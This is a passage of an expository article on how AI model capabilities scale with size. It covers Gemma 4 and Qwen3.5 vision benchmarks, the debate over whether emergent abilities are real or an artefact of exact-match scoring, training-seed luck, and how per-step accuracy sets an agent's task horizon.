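Visual scores also depend on the model family. Qwen3.5-4B leads Gemma E4B by almost 14 points on MMMU-Pro, while Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 31B are within two points of each other. Qwen3.5 improves little beyond 27B, with the 122B-A10B scoring 76.9% on MMMU-Pro and 86.2% on MathVision.

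### Image resolution can move a threshold

Comparing the two image settings helps separate perception from reasoning, because using fewer image tokens makes a picture harder to read without changing the question or the language model. InfographicVQA questions are about posters full of small text and figures, so scores on it should fall the most with fewer tokens.

| Gemma 4 | Image tokens | E2B | E4B | 12B | 31B |
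|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,120 | 44.2% | 52.6% | 69.1% | 76.9% |
| | 280 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 67.7% | 75.8% |
| InfographicVQA | 1,120 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| | 280 | 44.6% | 54.8% | 58.7% | 82.8% |

MMMU-Pro scores barely change, so fine detail can't account for much of the gap between small and large models on that test. Larger models must be better at something else, such as subject knowledge, reasoning or recognising what a picture shows overall.

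On InfographicVQA, where the largest gain occurs depends on the resolution. With 1,120 tokens, the gains per doubling are 0.29, 0.84 and 0.30, and the largest is between the E4B and the 12B. With 280 tokens, they are 0.42, 0.11 and 0.90, and the largest is between the 12B and the 31B. A threshold found at one resolution would therefore be wrong for the other.

The shift probably happens because the 12B has no encoder. It loses 30 points at the lower resolution, compared with 9 to 19 for the models with encoders. On OmniDocBench, a test of transcribing documents, it makes fewer errors than the E4B at high resolution but more at low resolution. An encoder can combine information from neighbouring patches before the language model receives them, which may matter most when the text is tiny. The 12B can do without an encoder if it gets enough image tokens.

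### Tests that saturate and tests that stay hard

VlmsAreBlind uses simple drawings, with questions such as whether two circles overlap or how often two lines cross. ZEROBench has 100 questions, chosen because the leading models of early 2025 failed all of them, and sub-questions that cover the intermediate steps. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed *BabyVision* to depend as little as possible on language and knowledge. It has 388 puzzles of the kind found in young children's activity books, such as following a tangled line or finding the matching shape, and adults score 94.1% on it.

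| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B | 122B-A10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VlmsAreBlind | 59.4% | 75.8% | 92.6% | 93.7% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| BabyVision, with code tool | – | – | 16.0% | 28.6% | 44.6% | 40.2% |
| BabyVision, without | – | – | 19.1% | 25.8% | 34.8% | 34.5% |
| ZEROBench | 0% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 10% | 9% |
| ZEROBench sub-questions | 12.9% | 17.1% | 26.3% | 31.1% | 36.2% | 36.2% |

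VlmsAreBlind has the clearest sharp gain of any Qwen3.5 test so far. The log-odds rise by 1.39 from 2B to 4B, compared with 0.58 per doubling below 2B and 0.15 from 4B to 9B. Unlike HMMT, it has scores on both sides of the jump.

Even so, 4B isn't a general threshold for language models to recognize simple shapes. Qwen3-VL, Qwen's previous family of vision models, scored 68.6% at 4B and only 79.5% at 235B, by Qwen's figures. The new 2B model almost matches that 235B model, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. Better training must account for most of the improvement. A short program can generate unlimited drawings like these, so Qwen may have trained on similar ones, though it hasn't said so.

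The tasks in BabyVision would be familiar to a six-year-old, but models are far from saturating the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the original study, scored 49.7%. It was especially poor at following a line through a tangle, scoring 13.2% compared with 89.5% for adults. A model that does well on MMMU-Pro therefore may not have mastered the simpler visual skills that people would expect to come first.

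The code tool lets the model write programs that process the picture, for instance by cropping or enlarging part of it. The tool raises the 27B's score by about 10 points and the 9B's by 3, but lowers the 4B's by 3. A 3-point difference on 388 puzzles could easily be chance, but two other tests show the same pattern. On TIR-Bench, which tests reasoning with image tools, the tool adds 9 points for the 4B, 14 for the 9B and 17.5 for the 27B. On V\*, a search for small details in large pictures, it lowers the 4B's score by 2 points and raises the 9B's by 2 and the 27B's by 5. Larger models seem to gain more from the same tool, so tests without tools may understate how much size matters for an agent.

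The main ZEROBench scores are too low to show much about the effect of model size. The 27B's 10% is ten correct answers, and the difference between 8 and 10 is well within the noise. Sub-question scores are more informative because they rise with each increase in size up to 27B, even from 4B to 9B, where the main score stays at 3%. Larger models get more of the intermediate steps right before they solve many more of the whole problems.

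### Finding items on a screen

An agent that operates a computer from screenshots needs to know where to click. ScreenSpot Pro gives a model a high-resolution screenshot of professional software and an instruction, and the model has to give the position of the right button or menu item. Qwen reports these scores:

| | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Pro | 46.5% | 54.5% (0.24) | 60.3% (0.24) | 65.2% (0.18) | 70.3% (0.15) |

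The curve has no jump anywhere. Each doubling brings a small gain, and the gains shrink gradually.

The 0.8B and 2B scores are without thinking. Qwen gives only one score for each larger model, and those models think by default, so comparing the 2B with the 4B probably means comparing a score without thinking to one with it. The effect is likely to be small, since thinking changes the 2B's score by half a point on RefCOCO, which asks a model to locate an object from a description.

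Even the 27B misses three targets in ten on ScreenSpot Pro, and the 122B-A10B does no better, at 70.4%. But an agent using a computer also has to know what to click next, and it can sometimes recover from a bad click. In Qwen's own comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores only 36.2% on ScreenSpot Pro but completes more OSWorld-Verified tasks than the 27B.

### Do small models see worse or reason worse?

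Comparing models with thinking on and off suggests that writing out their reasoning helps them work with what they have seen but doesn't help them read text. Thinking raises the 2B's score on EmbSpatialBench, a test of spatial relations, from 66.4% to 77.9%, according to Qwen. But it lowers the score on CC-OCR, a text-recognition test, from 75.8% to 72.9%. With thinking on, the 0.8B loses almost 10 points on transcribing documents, perhaps partly because it gets stuck in loops.

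Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025), in *Downscaling Intelligence*, ran a more controlled experiment than Gemma 4 or Qwen3.5 allows. They built four vision models that differed only in the language model, using Qwen3 at 8B, 4B, 1.7B and 0.6B. All four started with the same vision encoder and had the same training. The models first learned to connect image tokens to words from 558,000 captioned pictures, then trained on 574,000 single-image examples, and finally on about 459,000 examples that included tasks with several images.

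Most scores fell only modestly when the language model shrank from 8B to 0.6B parameters. The large losses were on tasks that require looking closely at the image. Scores fell by 48% on grounding, which means locating a described object, and by 38% on judging which of two images is more similar to a third. They fell much less on questions about science and general knowledge. The researchers also ran the 8B model without the pictures to measure how much each task depends on them. Scores generally fell more on tasks that depended more on the picture. The main exception was ImageNet, where the model names the object in a photograph. Even the 0.6B model did very well on it, probably because the task is visually simple and made up a large part of the training data.

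These results don't yet separate perception from reasoning, since a visual task can need both. The researchers therefore split the work between two models:

1. Qwen3-8B turned each question into an instruction about what to look for, such as "the heights of all bars and their values". This text was the same in every run.
2. A vision model followed the instruction and described the image in words.
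3. A text-only Qwen3 model read the description, without seeing the image, and answered the question.

The researchers then shrank the model in step 2 or step 3 while keeping the other fixed. Shrinking the describing model from 8B to 0.6B lowered average accuracy by 15 points on the kinds of task it had trained on and by 7 points on MMStar, a test from outside the training data. Shrinking the answering model lowered accuracy about as much. Even on questions meant to test logical reasoning, shrinking the describing model lowered accuracy by a similar amount or more. In mathematics it made little difference, which fits the small effect of image resolution on Gemma's MathVision scores.

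Other model families show a similar loss. On MMStar, replacing Gemma 3 12B with the 4B as the describing model lowered the score by 5.3 points, and replacing InternVL2.5 8B with the 2B lowered it by 4.3. Both comparisons kept the vision encoder fixed.

One weakness of the method is that the first model can pass on what it sees only through a written description, so a small model that sees a detail but leaves it out would seem to have poor perception. Endo and Yeung-Levy tested a remedy, and their results suggest that such omissions explain part of small models' apparent weakness. They trained the describing model further in captioning, and then in writing down exactly the details a question needs. The second stage alone improved the 0.6B model by 5.2 points on familiar tasks and 3.6 on MMStar. Finally, they let the answering model reason step by step. A 0.6B describing model and a 1.7B answering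 model together then scored 46.6% on MMStar, compared with 40.9% for an ordinary 1.7B vision model from the same study. Some of what looks like an effect of small size is therefore due to a lack of suitable training.

### What later studies found

In *What Makes a Gavagai?* (November 2026), Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima found that reasoning was Gemma 4's greater weakness. They showed models one picture of an invented animal that fits an unknown rule and a few that don't. The rule depends on a single attribute (shape, texture or pattern), and the model has to decide whether new pictures fit. They compared answers based on the model's own list of attributes with answers based on a correct list, using balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5.

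| Gemma 4 | E2B | E4B | 12B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own list of attributes | 0.520 | 0.514 | 0.541 | 0.719 |
| Correct list of attributes | 0.533 | 0.578 | 0.553 | 0.849 |

Even with perfect information about every picture, the three smaller models do little better than guessing. All three scored 1.0 when told the rule, so they can apply a rule but can't work it out. The 31B can often work it out, so its perception errors make a visible difference, lowering its score by 0.13. The other three models' small perception gaps don't show that they see well, because a model that is close to guessing with perfect information can't score much lower with flawed information.

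In the InternVL3.5 family, by contrast, perception is the main obstacle for every model from 8B up. Given correct attributes, the 8B model scores 0.824 and the 38B scores 0.959, but with their own attribute lists they score 0.539 and 0.681. So there is no general size at which the bottleneck shifts between perception and reasoning. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) accounts for this by estimating, for each model and benchmark separately, how many errors better perception or better reasoning would fix.

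On photographs of newly described species, the encoder-free 12B scored 0.861, compared with 0.834 for the 31B and 0.677 for the E4B. Smaller models fairly often beat larger ones on narrow visual skills. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models from four families with thinking off, and compared every pair of sizes within a family on every category of question. The smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly in 375 of 10,434 comparisons. Many of these results may be due to chance, since only 133 passed a significance test even before correction for the number of comparisons, and the researchers treat those tests as exploratory.

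Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones in the same family by margins that are hard to dismiss. Qwen3-VL-4B solved 84% of the jigsaw questions in BLINK, a test of visual perception, while the 32B solved 62%. On most benchmarks, though, the largest model in each family was at or near the top. These reversals were most common on BLINK, at 14% of comparisons, and rare on diagrams, at 1.5%. A developer whose application depends on one visual skill would benefit from testing several sizes on that skill, because the model with the best overall score may not be the best at it.

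## Are the sharp gains real, or do they come from how scores are computed?

Qwen3.5's scores jump between the 2B and 4B models on VlmsAreBlind, a test that uses simple drawings, and seem to do the same on the HMMT mathematics exams. Scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can make steady improvement look sudden, and researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of the known jumps arose that way. Scoring explains much of the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic, the best-known example, but only a small part of the HMMT jump. Luck in training may also matter, because some abilities appear in one training run but not in another of the same size.

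### The claim that abilities emerge

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against scale, such an ability stays close to random guessing up to some critical scale and then rises well above it. They collected dozens of examples from earlier work, including these:

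| Test | Model family | Size at which the ability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, 3 digits | GPT-3 | 13B |
| Addition and subtraction, 4–5 digits | GPT-3 | 175B |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175B |
| MMLU, 30 of the subjects | Chinchilla | 70B |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540B |

Results on Word in Context made the idea persuasive. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on it even at 175B parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault. Google's PaLM later beat guessing at 540B without the design change they had proposed. Perhaps larger models would also manage other tasks that no model could yet do.

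Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the model size at which an ability appears, and they didn't claim that an ability needs a fixed number of parameters. In their own examples, that size varies between model families. On one arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 began to succeed at 13B parameters and Google's LaMDA at 68B.

The most cited example is three-digit addition. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report that every GPT-3 model below 6B parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, while the 13B model got 8% and the 175B model got 80%. Training loss fell smoothly over the same range. They compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. Loss is an average over all the training text, and addition is a tiny part of it, so performance on addition can change quickly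 with little effect on the average.

The rise from 8% to 80% is less abrupt than it sounds, because the 175B model is more than 13 times as large as the 13B model. The log-odds rise by 3.83 over 3.75 doublings in model size, or 1.02 per doubling. Qwen3.5 gains more than twice as much per doubling on HMMT between 2B and 4B. The definition of a sharp gain also requires the curve to flatten afterwards, and we can't tell whether it did because there was no larger GPT-3 model.

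### How exact-match scoring makes steady progress look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharp gains come from the researcher's choice of metric. In an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

Their main target was exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every token is right. Suppose that an answer has *L* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

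exact-match accuracy = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*^*L*.

With *L* = 5, a model that gets half its tokens right produces a fully correct answer only 0.5⁵ = 3% of the time. Here is an invented family in which the log-odds of getting a token right rise by exactly 0.8 at every doubling:

| | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 16B | 32B | 64B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token right (*p*) | 31% | 50% | 69% | 83% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
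| Whole answer right (*p*⁵) | 0.3% | 3.1% | 15.6% | 39.9% | 64.8% | 81.9% | 91.3% |
| Gain in log-odds of *p*⁵ | – | 2.42 | 1.75 | 1.27 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 3.45 | 2.50 | 1.55 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the smallest model onwards, with no sudden change at 4B or 8B. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would probably say that the ability appears around those sizes, even though the models below 4B were already improving.

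The log-odds remove some of this illusion but not all of it. For a small improvement in *p*, exact match multiplies the gain in log-odds by

*L* / (1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*^(*L*−1)).

The multiplier is close to *L* when *p* is small and falls towards 1 as *p* approaches 100%. Exact match therefore exaggerates gains most when nearly every answer is wrong. As long as the log-odds per token rise steadily, exact match alone can't produce a sharp gain in log-odds, so such a gain is harder to dismiss as an effect of scoring than a bend in a graph of percentages.

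We can estimate how often GPT-3 models get each digit right in addition from their whole-answer scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives a score of 1% for a 6B model. If an answer has four digits and each is independently and equally likely to be right, scores of 1% at 6B, 8% at 13B and 80% at 175B correspond to 32%, 53% and 95% of digits right. In log-odds, the whole-answer scores rise by 1.93 per doubling of model size up to 13B and by 1.02 after that, while the digit scores rise almost steadily, by 0.81 and then 0.73. This estimate is rough because GPT-3's tokens don't match single digits and one carrying mistake can spoil several digits. Ganguli and colleagues also give only an upper limit for the small models, and a lower true score would make the first rise steeper. Still, ordinary improvement on each digit could explain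 most of the jump.

The jump still matters to users. An accountant who needs a correct total can't use one with four of its five digits right, so exact match is the appropriate metric for finding the smallest usable model. The jump is less surprising, though, because a quantity that improves steadily in small models gives some warning of what a larger one will do. The same arithmetic applies to an agent's task, which may take hundreds of steps.

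### Changing the metric and enlarging the test

A small test set makes the illusion worse, because a model that rarely succeeds can score zero and seem to lack the ability altogether. In the invented family, the 1B model answers 0.3% of questions correctly. On a 50-question test, it would score zero 87% of the time, and the 2B would do so 20% of the time. On 10,000 questions, the 1B would get about 29 right and the 2B about 310.

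Schaeffer and colleagues tested both parts of the argument on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. First they replaced accuracy with token edit distance, which counts the token changes, additions and removals needed to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. Then they went back to accuracy and generated many more test questions. The small models scored above chance, and accuracy rose with size roughly as the *p*^*L* formula predicts.

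"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and finds that most of its metrics never produce emergent abilities. In the LaMDA family, changing the metric removed the signs of emergence. The paper also reports deliberately creating jumps in image-processing networks.

Berti and colleagues raise several objections to these results, including that edit distance can reward bad arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is wrong by only one digit but by 7,000 in value. This is a good reason not to measure arithmetic skill by edit distance. It is a weaker objection to the argument about jumps, which requires only some sign that the models were improving before their accuracy rose.

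Another objection is that the graphs for the larger test set plot accuracy on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as one from 1% to 10%. Some of the curves still climb from below 10% to nearly 100% between about 10B and 100B parameters. Berti and colleagues reasonably say that a rise of that size hasn't disappeared, though the new data do show that it started above zero.

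The BIG-Bench result depends on a strict cut-off. Schaeffer and colleagues divided the difference between the best and worst scores in a model family by the median difference between scores at neighbouring sizes, and called a result emergent only if the ratio exceeded 100. Berti and colleagues point out that scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give a ratio of only 8.5. The same calculation gives 7.5 for Qwen3.5's scores on the February HMMT exam and 3.8 for its VlmsAreBlind scores. A cut-off of 100 would exclude every jump described so far, so we can infer little about jumps of the size that matter here from how rarely BIG-Bench results exceed it.

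Some jumps also remain when the metric gives partial credit. Berti and colleagues' examples include naming chemical elements, transcribing phonetic symbols and translating French into English. The translation result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because its metric, BLEU, gives credit for matching runs of up to four words. A four-word run matches only if all four words are right, so errors on individual words still compound to some extent.

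### Thresholds in training loss

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, writing that exact match can disguise gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned more probability to the correct answers as they grew, even while their scores stayed flat. But they added that many of the jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single choice and *L* is 1.

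Multiple-choice accuracy can still hide progress. A model might raise the probability of the right option from 10% to 24% and get no credit because another option is still slightly more likely. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) checked for this with metrics that use the probabilities themselves.

Researchers trained more than 30 models, from 300M to 32B parameters, with the same design and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. For the three largest runs, at 1.5B, 6B and 32B, they saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens and tested each copy on twelve benchmarks. When they plotted scores against training loss instead of model size, the three models followed the same curve, so a small model did about as well as a large one with the same loss.

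Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start. Scores on the other four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues also plotted the probability that the models gave the right option on MMLU and C-Eval, and it too stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold.

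The third metric they used, the Brier score, needs more care. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better, and it did improve before the threshold. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. If a model always gives option A a probability of 100%, it is right a quarter of the time and scores 1.5 on average. If it always gives each of the four options 25%, it scores

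0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

The second model has only learned to be less confident. Before the threshold, the real models did no better than 0.75. Du and colleagues think the same effect explains why jumps seemed to vanish when Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Brier score to four BIG-Bench tasks. If the published scores are averaged over the answer options, as Du and colleagues suspect, only the largest model did better than assigning every option equal probability.

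They reply similarly to researchers who found that the right answer becomes steadily more probable as models grow. The wrong options can become more probable at the same time, which would happen if a model learned what an answer looks like before learning which one is correct.

These results are good evidence that some abilities have a real starting point. They are weaker evidence for jumps, since the scores climb "gradually" once the loss falls below 2.2. On a graph of a model family, that would produce a bend followed by a slope, rather than a steep rise that soon flattens. Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics only on the two exams, so the threshold on GSM8K still depends on exact-match scoring.

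A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size, but not a fixed one. For a given amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters *N* roughly as

loss = *L*∞ + (*N*₀ / *N*)^*α*,

where *L*∞ is the loss that an unlimited number of parameters would still leave, and *N*₀ and *α* are constants found from data. If the ability starts when the loss reaches *η*, the smallest model that has it contains

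*N* = *N*₀ × (*η* − *L*∞)^(−1/*α*)

parameters. This number is very sensitive to training. With an invented but plausible *α* of 0.3, suppose that better training lowers *L*∞ from 0.3 below the threshold to 0.4 below it. The required size then falls by a factor of 2.6. A 6B model that Du and colleagues trained on 250 billion tokens never got beyond guessing on MMLU, while their 6B model trained on 3 trillion did. The value of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other families either, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

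### When rare data becomes worth learning

The mix of training data can produce a steeper jump than Du's bends. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 14M to 410M parameters on ordinary web text mixed with short biographies of 320,000 invented people. The biographies made up between 10% and 40% of the text. The models were tested on completing sentences about each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer.

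Models below a certain size remembered almost nothing about the people in the biographies, while slightly larger ones recalled more than 60% of the facts. This threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the training text. Gu and colleagues report that the transitions also appear in validation loss, the loss on text held back from training, so they don't depend on a pass-or-fail metric.

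Their explanation is that a model has limited room and fills it with whatever lowers its loss the most. Suppose using one more unit of room for web text lowers a small model's loss by 10, and using it for biographies lowers it by 3. The small model then learns no biographies. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in the web text, so another unit used there lowers its loss by only 2, less than the 3 from biographies. Because the biographies are all about equally useful, the larger model starts to learn many of them at once.

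Extra training hardly helped a model below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained a 70M-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, a fifth of them from the biographies. Each person appeared about 3,000 times in training, but the model's recall stayed near zero.

The effect extends beyond memorised facts. In another experiment, the models had to find the largest of 30 numbers, and the ability again appeared past a certain size. With a richer training mix, a 70M model reached 60% accuracy after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples, far too few for it to have memorised the answers.

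Real model families could show similar jumps, since specialised material makes up a small share of their training text. But the biographies were unusually uniform. A developer's mathematics data includes easy and hard material, common and rare, and models would probably begin learning the different parts at different sizes, so the overall mathematics score would rise more gradually. All the models in the size experiment were also smaller than the smallest Qwen3.5 model.

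### Luck between training runs

Developers almost always publish one training run per model size. Each run's starting parameter values and data order are random and depend on a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same models repeatedly with different seeds and found that some abilities appear in only some runs.

In one task, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards with hints to mark each digit's position, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the number of layers and the width of the layers separately, and trained 200 models at each setting. For a second task, counting from one number to another, they trained 250. These models practised on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60.

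At many sizes, some of the addition models could handle the longer numbers, others mostly failed, and few fell in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually. The most common score, however, stayed low while failures outnumbered successes, then jumped once successes became more common. A researcher who trained one model per size would usually get a score close to the most common one, and so would usually see a jump.

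The pattern of scores also depended on which runs the researcher picked. In the counting task, with the same data and training settings, scores jumped suddenly as the models grew with one seed but followed a nearly straight line with another.

The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, each model's loss on the worst token of every answer, so exact-match scoring didn't cause the split. Size also mattered, since no one-layer model learned to count beyond its training range, however wide it was. Successful runs first appeared in substantial numbers at three layers, or at a width of two attention heads (the parts of a layer that work side by side to draw on earlier tokens), and the most common score didn't jump until the models were larger still. The smallest model that *can* learn a task may therefore be much smaller than one that usually learns it in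 a single run.

Suppose that a developer trains one model at each of five sizes, and that the chance of acquiring some ability rises with size, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. In 57% of such families, the smaller models lack the ability and the larger ones all have it, so the family seems to have a clear threshold, which can fall at any of the four steps between sizes. In another 41%, at least one model lacks an ability that a smaller one has. Qwen3-VL-4B's large lead over the 32B on jigsaw questions could have arisen by chance in this way, though it would take repeated training runs to find out.

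Training a full-sized language model hundreds of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues took models from Qwen2.5, an earlier Qwen family, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news articles and MMLU questions. They report doing this 80 times for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the 1.5B model.

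When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 0.5B models scored close to zero. At 10%, some scored near zero and the rest scored 25% or above. Once the share passed 20%, all of them scored about 25% or more, which the 1.5B models had already done at a 10% share. The models also split into two groups by their loss on the MMLU questions, but their loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster.

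This experiment is less relevant to reasoning than it first appears. Blind guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores near zero isn't giving valid answers. The runs differed mainly in whether the model had relearned the multiple-choice format, and only some of the successful runs had also recovered knowledge. A damaged and repaired model's results may also depend more on luck than those of a normally trained one. The experiment does show that the split can occur in a real language model with half a billion parameters.

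Training a larger model doesn't always make the outcome more certain. In a third experiment, small models learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. Models with three layers mixed the rules and scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different questions. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

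In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced part of this luck to events inside the model. They compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14M to 410M, using published copies saved throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. The probability of the right number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved copies. The timing of this jump varied by seed and was earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models never made the jump, but all ten did at 160M and at 410M.

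The attention heads changed when the rise came. Before it, the important heads spread their attention almost evenly over the earlier numbers. Afterwards, some attended to the previous number and others to the place where the sequence had last reached the same point. To test whether this caused the rise, Baherwani and colleagues took the copy of the model saved just before it and forced 16 of its heads to use the later attention patterns. This change alone recovered most of the missing performance.

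Larger models have more heads, and in separate experiments on artificial tasks, adding heads made the right patterns easier to learn. That would explain why the chance of success grows with size. It also means that a small model without an ability may not have learned the pattern yet, in which case more training could help. More training didn't help in Gu's experiment, so jumps in different abilities probably have different causes. Gu and colleagues repeated one series of runs with three seeds, and recall varied by only about 3 points. Three seeds are too few to rule out a rare failure, but luck clearly wasn't the main reason for that transition.

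### Pooling thousands of models

If jumps occur at random model sizes, averaging over many models should smooth them out. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) that averaged results across models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. The analysis covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and 4,569 models on six harder ones, including GPQA and a set of difficult competition mathematics problems.

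Sun and Wang fitted a flexible curve of score against model size for each of twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. Some curves rose and fell in waves. Gains levelled off at around 7B parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84B on the harder ones. Scores then declined on three of the harder ones. They call the pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

This is strong evidence against the idea that an ability appears at the same size in every family. Like the pooled analysis by Zhang and colleagues, though, it can't rule out jumps within families. Eight families could each jump from 10% to 90% in a single doubling of size, the first between 1B and 2B, the next between 2B and 4B, and so on. The pooled average would then rise by a steady 10 points per doubling, even though every family had a sharp gain.

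The analysis did include a term for each model's architecture, which allows some architectures to score higher than others overall. This term moves a curve up or down, but lining up jumps that occur at different model sizes would require moving it sideways. The fitting method also favours smooth curves, so it would turn a step into a slope. Many models on a public leaderboard are adapted from the same few base models, so thousands of entries represent far fewer independent training runs.

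A better test would fit a separate curve to each model family, but few families have models of enough different sizes for that. Aligning the families at their steepest points would create false jumps, because random errors would make one step between sizes look steepest in every family.

### What remains of the jumps in Qwen3.5

The *p*^*L* argument removes only a small part of Qwen's leap on HMMT. If one mistake in *L* equally difficult steps ruins a solution, we can convert the February scores at 2B, 4B and 9B into success rates per step, which rise as follows in log-odds:

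| Number of steps | Gain per doubling, 2B to 4B | 4B to 9B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the published score) | 2.26 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 1.71 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 1.62 | 0.42 |
| No limit | 1.59 | 0.42 |

The gain from 2B to 4B is almost four times the next gain, regardless of the number of steps, so something besides all-or-nothing scoring must have improved the 4B model or held back the 2B model. The 2B model's thinking loops may have held it back.

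VlmsAreBlind shows the clearest sharp gain in the family, but it has a different scoring problem, and the sharpness depends partly on how much a model can score by luck. Its answers are mostly single words or numbers, so compounding hardly matters, but a model can guess whether two circles overlap, and lucky guesses hide some of the early progress. Without a correction for guessing, the gain per doubling is 0.58 below 2B and 1.39 above it. If blind guessing would earn 30%, removing those marks changes the gains to 0.73 and 1.50, and the upper one is still just over twice as steep. If guessing would earn 40%, they become 0.85 and 1.57, and the jump no longer passes the twice-as-steep test.

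It is reasonable to take the remaining rise seriously, because work on loss thresholds and data mixing has found real transitions under continuous metrics. But Zhao's results make it risky to tie the rise to a particular model size. Qwen released one 2B model and one 4B model, and nobody outside the company knows whether a 2B model trained with another seed would have scored similarly. The scoring question is easier to settle because the weights are public. Anyone can measure how much probability the 0.8B, 2B and 4B models give to each correct answer on VlmsAreBlind, and see whether that also jumps.

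## Why can a small gain per step decide whether a long task succeeds?

An agent's task can take dozens or hundreds of steps, and one bad step often spoils the result. When it does, the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances of getting each step right, just as the chance of an exact-match answer is the product of the chances of getting each token right. Raising a model's success rate at each step by one percentage point may therefore take it from usually failing a long task to usually completing it.

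### The horizon formula

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *p*^*n*. Its horizon length *H* is the number of steps at which this falls to the required success rate *s*, so

*p*^*H* = *s*.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *H* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), and therefore

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

With a step accuracy of 99% and a required success rate of 50%, the horizon is −0.693 / −0.01005, or 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it is 693 steps. That gain of 0.9 percentage points multiplies the horizon by ten, while a gain from 80% to 90% only raises it from about 3 steps to 7. When *p* is close to 1, ln(*p*) is close to −(1 − *p*), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon.

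The horizon also depends heavily on how often the user needs the agent to succeed. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can handle tasks of only about 10 steps if it must complete 90% of them.

The formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the agent never recovers, so any error ruins the task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the formula from these assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and note that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar ones in a 2023 talk, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

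Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles with each new generation of models, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Step accuracy then has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. On a test of single steps, progress would seem to be running out, even though the length of task the models can complete keeps doubling.

### A smooth cause with a steep effect

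Here is an invented family in which the error rate per step halves with each size:

| | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Success on 10 steps | 43% | 66% | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| Success on 50 steps | 2% | 13% | 36% | 61% | 78% |
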